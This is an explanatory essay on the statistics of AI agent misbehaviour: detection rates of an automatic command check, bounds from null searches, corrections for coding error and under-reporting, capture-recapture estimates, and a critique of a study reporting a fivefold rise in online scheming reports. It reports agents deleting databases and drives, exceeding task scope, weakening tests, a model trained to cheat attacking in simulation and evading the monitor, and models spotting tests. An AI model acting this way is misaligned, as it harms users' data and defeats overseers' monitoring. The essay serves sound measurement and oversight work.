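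Detection rates also vary between incidents. Anthropic examined how auto mode, its automatic check on risky commands, would have handled the models' actions in three of the incidents. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that model's attack looked like a normal exercise. Because the true rate differs this much between incidents, researchers can't correct a count of blocked actions with a single detection rate.

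A search that finds nothing does not establish a rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Anthropic tested eight production models in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none carried out the attack. A ninth model, which Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks, did so in 38% of runs, with an error bar from about 26% to 52%, which suggests about 50 runs. If each of the eight production models also had 50 runs, any one of them could still have a true attack rate as high as 6% in that simulation. This bound assumes that the investigators would have recognized every attack, and it doubles if they would have recognized only half.

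### An invented example

In this invented example, a company's agents run a million sessions, and users send in 400 reports of unwanted actions. Coders attribute 120 of the reports to misalignment and 160 to ambiguous instructions, and can't determine the cause of the other 120. To keep the arithmetic short, the example has no operator errors and at most one report per session.

The misaligned share of the reports is between 30% (120 out of 400), if none of the undetermined cases involved misalignment, and 60% (240 out of 400), if all of them did. This range requires no assumptions about the undetermined cases. Analysts often drop those cases, which gives 43% (120 out of 280) but assumes that they have the same mix of causes as the others.

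The company can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the undetermined cases more thoroughly. Suppose it obtains full logs for 30 of the 120 and finds misalignment in nine. The best estimate is then that 36 of the 120 are misaligned, which brings the overall share to 39%. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 44%.

Coders also make mistakes in the cases they do decide. Sensitivity is the share of truly misaligned cases that they label as misaligned, and specificity is the share of truly ambiguous cases that they label as ambiguous. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and it works equally well here:

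true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.85, the estimated share of misaligned cases among the 280 decided cases is (0.429 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.85 − 1), or about 49%. That is 137 cases instead of the observed 120. At those error rates, coders would correctly label 72% of the 137 as misaligned (99 cases) and wrongly add 15% of the 143 ambiguous ones (21 cases), which gives the observed total of 120.

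The result depends heavily on the two error rates. With a specificity of 0.75 instead of 0.85, the corrected share would be 38%. With a specificity below about 0.57, it would be negative, which is impossible, so the assumed error rates would have to be wrong. The company would need to measure both rates on cases whose true cause it knows. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show which type of error is more common. Even the causes used for this check would be uncertain, since two researchers in the study of real coding sessions agreed on the cause in only 65% of cases.

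The last correction is for events that nobody reported. Someone whose agent ignored a direct order is probably more likely to complain than someone who realizes their own request was vague. Suppose users report one misaligned event in five but only one ambiguous case in twenty. The 137 misaligned reports then represent about 684 events and the 143 ambiguous ones about 2,863, so the misaligned share falls to 19%.

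| Treatment of the 400 reports | Misaligned share | Misaligned events per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined cases counted as not misaligned | 30% | 120 |
| Undetermined cases counted as misaligned | 60% | 240 |
| Undetermined cases dropped | 43% | 120 |
| Dropped, with coding errors corrected | 49% | 137 |
| Dropped, with coding errors and under-reporting corrected | 19% | 684 |
| Both corrections, with undetermined cases put back | 12% to 31% | 684 to 1,284 |

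Correcting for under-reporting lowers misalignment's share of the problem but raises the rate of misaligned sessions. A company that wanted to look good could therefore publish the corrected share and the uncorrected rate, and each number would be defensible on its own. Converting the events into an alignment rate hides the increase almost completely. The corrections lower the alignment rate only from 99.99% to 99.93%, even though they raise the number of misaligned sessions nearly sixfold.

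### Why aviation distrusts its own reports

The reporting probabilities in the example are guesses, and measuring the real ones would be hard. Aviation has the same problem. Pilots, controllers and others have sent voluntary, confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The FAA, which pays for the system, warns that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", but recommends them for identifying hazards.

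Some people don't report an event because they don't know about the reporting system, have little motive to use it, or don't think the event was serious enough. The FAA gives limited immunity from penalties to those who report within ten days, so a pilot who has broken a rule has an extra reason to report. That pilot may also play down their own part in the event. The user of an AI agent is similarly tempted to remember a vague prompt as a clear one.

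Another reason is that hardly anyone checks the reports. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify them. The FAA compared pilots' estimates with flight recorders and found that even experienced pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. People also report only some incidents, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the database and reports of accidents go to a different agency. Someone who searched the database for the worst outcomes would therefore wrongly conclude that there were none.

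The number of reports to the system can rise without a matching rise in danger. Its director told the International Federation of Airworthiness that the system received about 100 reports in its first year and 108,000 in 2019. The number rose because more people had heard of the system and trusted it, not because flying had become a thousand times more dangerous.

The standard remedy is to sample events instead of waiting for reports. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) reviewed NASA's attempt to do this with a large survey of pilots. The National Academies point out that valid conclusions about a whole population require probability sampling, in which people are selected at random and everyone has a known chance of selection. But the survey's questions lumped together very different kinds of flying, and some pilots gave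 implausibly high answers. Even a good sample can't produce a reliable rate if the event being counted is badly defined.

A company with complete logs can sample sessions directly, and its agents can't decline to take part. But misaligned actions may be rare. At 684 per million, a random sample of 2,000 sessions would contain one or two, and the company would need about 146,000 sessions to expect 100. Language models can read that many, but a model that wrongly flagged one clean session in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million sessions, more than the 684 real cases. People would have to check the sessions it flagged and a sample of those it passed.

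### Estimating the cases nobody found

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many cases are missing when two sources have looked for the same thing. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second batch, and see how many have marks. If the batches have n₁ and n₂ fish, and m of the second batch are marked, the estimated population is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose that users report 200 misaligned sessions, a monitoring program flags 150, and 30 sessions are on both lists. The program caught 30 of the users' 200 cases, or 15%. If it also caught 15% of all cases, there are about 1,000 in total. The two lists together contain 320 different sessions, so about 680 would be on neither list.

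The estimate's accuracy depends on four assumptions. Both lists must cover the same sessions and use the same definition of a case. Whoever compares them must match the cases correctly, since missing ten of the 30 matches would raise the estimate from 1,000 to 1,500. Within a list, every case should have about the same chance of appearing. And being on one list must not change a case's chance of being on the other.

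Agent incidents are likely to violate the last two assumptions. The user and the monitor are both likely to detect a deleted database, but both may miss a quietly weakened test, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. A monitor that blocks actions has the opposite effect because the user sees no harm to report, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of this dependence, but not the cases that no list could contain.

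Anthropic's July search found six runs, and its September search found those six and one more. The formula gives 6 × 7 / 6 = 7, which suggests that nothing is missing. But that total may be too low, because the searches were not independent. The people who designed the September search already knew about all seven runs, and the same company ran both searches with its own models. Comparing METR's catalogue with the AI Incident Database would produce a huge and meaningless total, because their entry rules differ so much that the overlap would be close to zero.

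### A fivefold rise in reported scheming

The most widely reported claim of a trend comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that agent misbehaviour reported online had grown almost fivefold in five months. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts on X that included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They counted 65 incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026.

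| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Incidents after merging duplicate posts | 698 |

They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they count "scheming-related" incidents, which require only misalignment or concealment. A single action that differs from what the user asked for can count as misalignment, so the definition is nearly as broad as She and colleagues'. The score is meant to exclude ordinary errors. A post gets 5 if scheming-related behaviour is a more plausible explanation than a mundane one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is a little doubtful.

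Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts, so the total depends heavily on how the model tells a 4 from a 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the model's scores on 52 posts with those of two human reviewers. The weighted kappa was 0.77 between the model and the reviewers, higher than the 0.70 between the reviewers themselves. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, which suits a nine-point scale, but a model could do well on it while often confusing 4 with 5.

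There is no separate category for unclear instructions. The scoring prompt tells the model to choose "mundane error" when in doubt, so undetermined cases are not counted, as in the 30% version of the invented example. This rule is cautious for any single post, but some misreadings were still counted. In one of the 698 incidents, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire D: drive after being told to clear a cache, and the researchers write that it "misinterpreted" the instruction. They also concede that the most harmful cases might be better explained by limited ability, including poor interpretation of what users wanted.

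The default to mundane error can also create a trend. A cropped screenshot of an apology may get a 4, while a post that shows the order, the command and the apology may get a 5 for the same behaviour. If people learn to post fuller evidence, the count will rise even if the agents' behaviour doesn't change.

Merging duplicates mostly worked. The researchers reduced 112 posts about one deleted inbox to a single incident. But they counted five posts about Replit as five incidents, although they describe one as a later report of the production database deletion, another as a follow-up to a different deletion, and a third as a round-up of several agents' failures. The database deletion also happened in July 2025, three months before the collection period began. A handful of such errors would hardly change a total of 698, but they show that the series dates incidents by when people posted about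 them.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues anticipated the objection that people were simply posting more about AI. The number of posts that passed the screening grew by a factor of only 1.7 over the period, and the number with a negative reaction to AI by only 1.3. This is good evidence that more posting doesn't explain the rise. But growth in the use of agents still could, because a person who moves from a chatbot to a coding agent has many more chances to see a file deleted. If agent use tripled and the share of users who post good evidence rose by about 60%, the count would rise almost fivefold even if agents behaved no differently.

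The researchers acknowledge that measuring a propensity would require knowing how often models had a chance to scheme and didn't take it, which public posts can't show. They list more capable models, wider adoption and changes in reporting as possible causes, alongside a change in the models' propensities. Tang and colleagues' study of coding sessions, which does have a denominator, found fewer breakdowns per message over an overlapping period, but it measured much milder events.

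Press coverage left out these caveats. Common Dreams reported that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* presented the count as a tendency and gave the number of transcripts as over 18,000, a tenth of the real figure. The OECD's monitor lists the study as a separate entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), so anyone who counts the monitor's entries will count this study of 698 incidents as an additional incident.

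More headlines followed in August 2026. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases in July and described a "record pace", and the monitor added OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gave the exact figures as 306 in July and 158 in June, with a total of 1,664 for the year so far. But the original study had counted 319 in the month to 12 March. July's daily average of 9.9 was almost the same as that month's 10.0, so a headline comparing July with March could have reported no increase. If the method had not changed, the count had halved by June and then recovered.

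None of this rules out that agents were getting worse. The posts are good evidence that particular behaviours occur outside laboratories, including some missing from the AI Incident Database, and a sudden rise in posts is a good reason to investigate. But they can't show how often agents misbehave per use.

### A rate that moves while the model stays the same

Better prompts can lower a rate without any change in the model. In UnderSpecBench, agents went beyond the task's scope in 22.3% of all runs when the instruction named its target and 51.8% when the target was described most vaguely. A team that wrote half its instructions in each of these ways would see a rate of 37%. If it trained its staff to name the target nine times out of ten, the rate would fall to 25%, and its managers might well credit the drop to a new version of the agent.

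Better prompts can also make misalignment look worse. In the invented example, the corrected figures were 684 misaligned events and 2,863 ambiguous cases. If clearer instructions halved the ambiguous cases, users would lose far fewer databases, but the misaligned share would rise from 19% to 32% even though the number of misaligned events stayed the same.

More reporting has a similar effect. If the company adds a one-click report button, users may start to report misunderstandings they once ignored. Suppose the button raises the share of ambiguous cases that get reported from one in twenty to one in five, and leaves the reporting rate for misaligned events unchanged. The number of decided reports rises from 280 to about 709, and the misaligned share falls from 49% to 19%. A journalist could report that complaints had more than doubled, and the company could reply that its agents were better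 aligned, even though only the reporting had changed.

Epidemiologists correct for a changing mix by standardizing. A town with many old people has a high death rate, so they calculate the rate in each age group and combine the results using the same age structure for every town. A company can do the same by publishing separate rates for clear and unclear instructions, and for reversible and irreversible actions, and combining them with weights that stay fixed from month to month. This removes the effect of better prompts but not the effect of a new reporting button. To remove that too, the company would have to draw its cases from a random sample of sessions.

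The company can also keep a fixed set of recorded tasks and run each new model on all of them. If the old model's rate of misbehavior has doubled in the field but stayed the same on those tasks, something other than the model has changed. The tasks become less representative as people find new uses for agents, and newer models may recognize them as tests, so the company would still need the field reports to find out which tasks to add.
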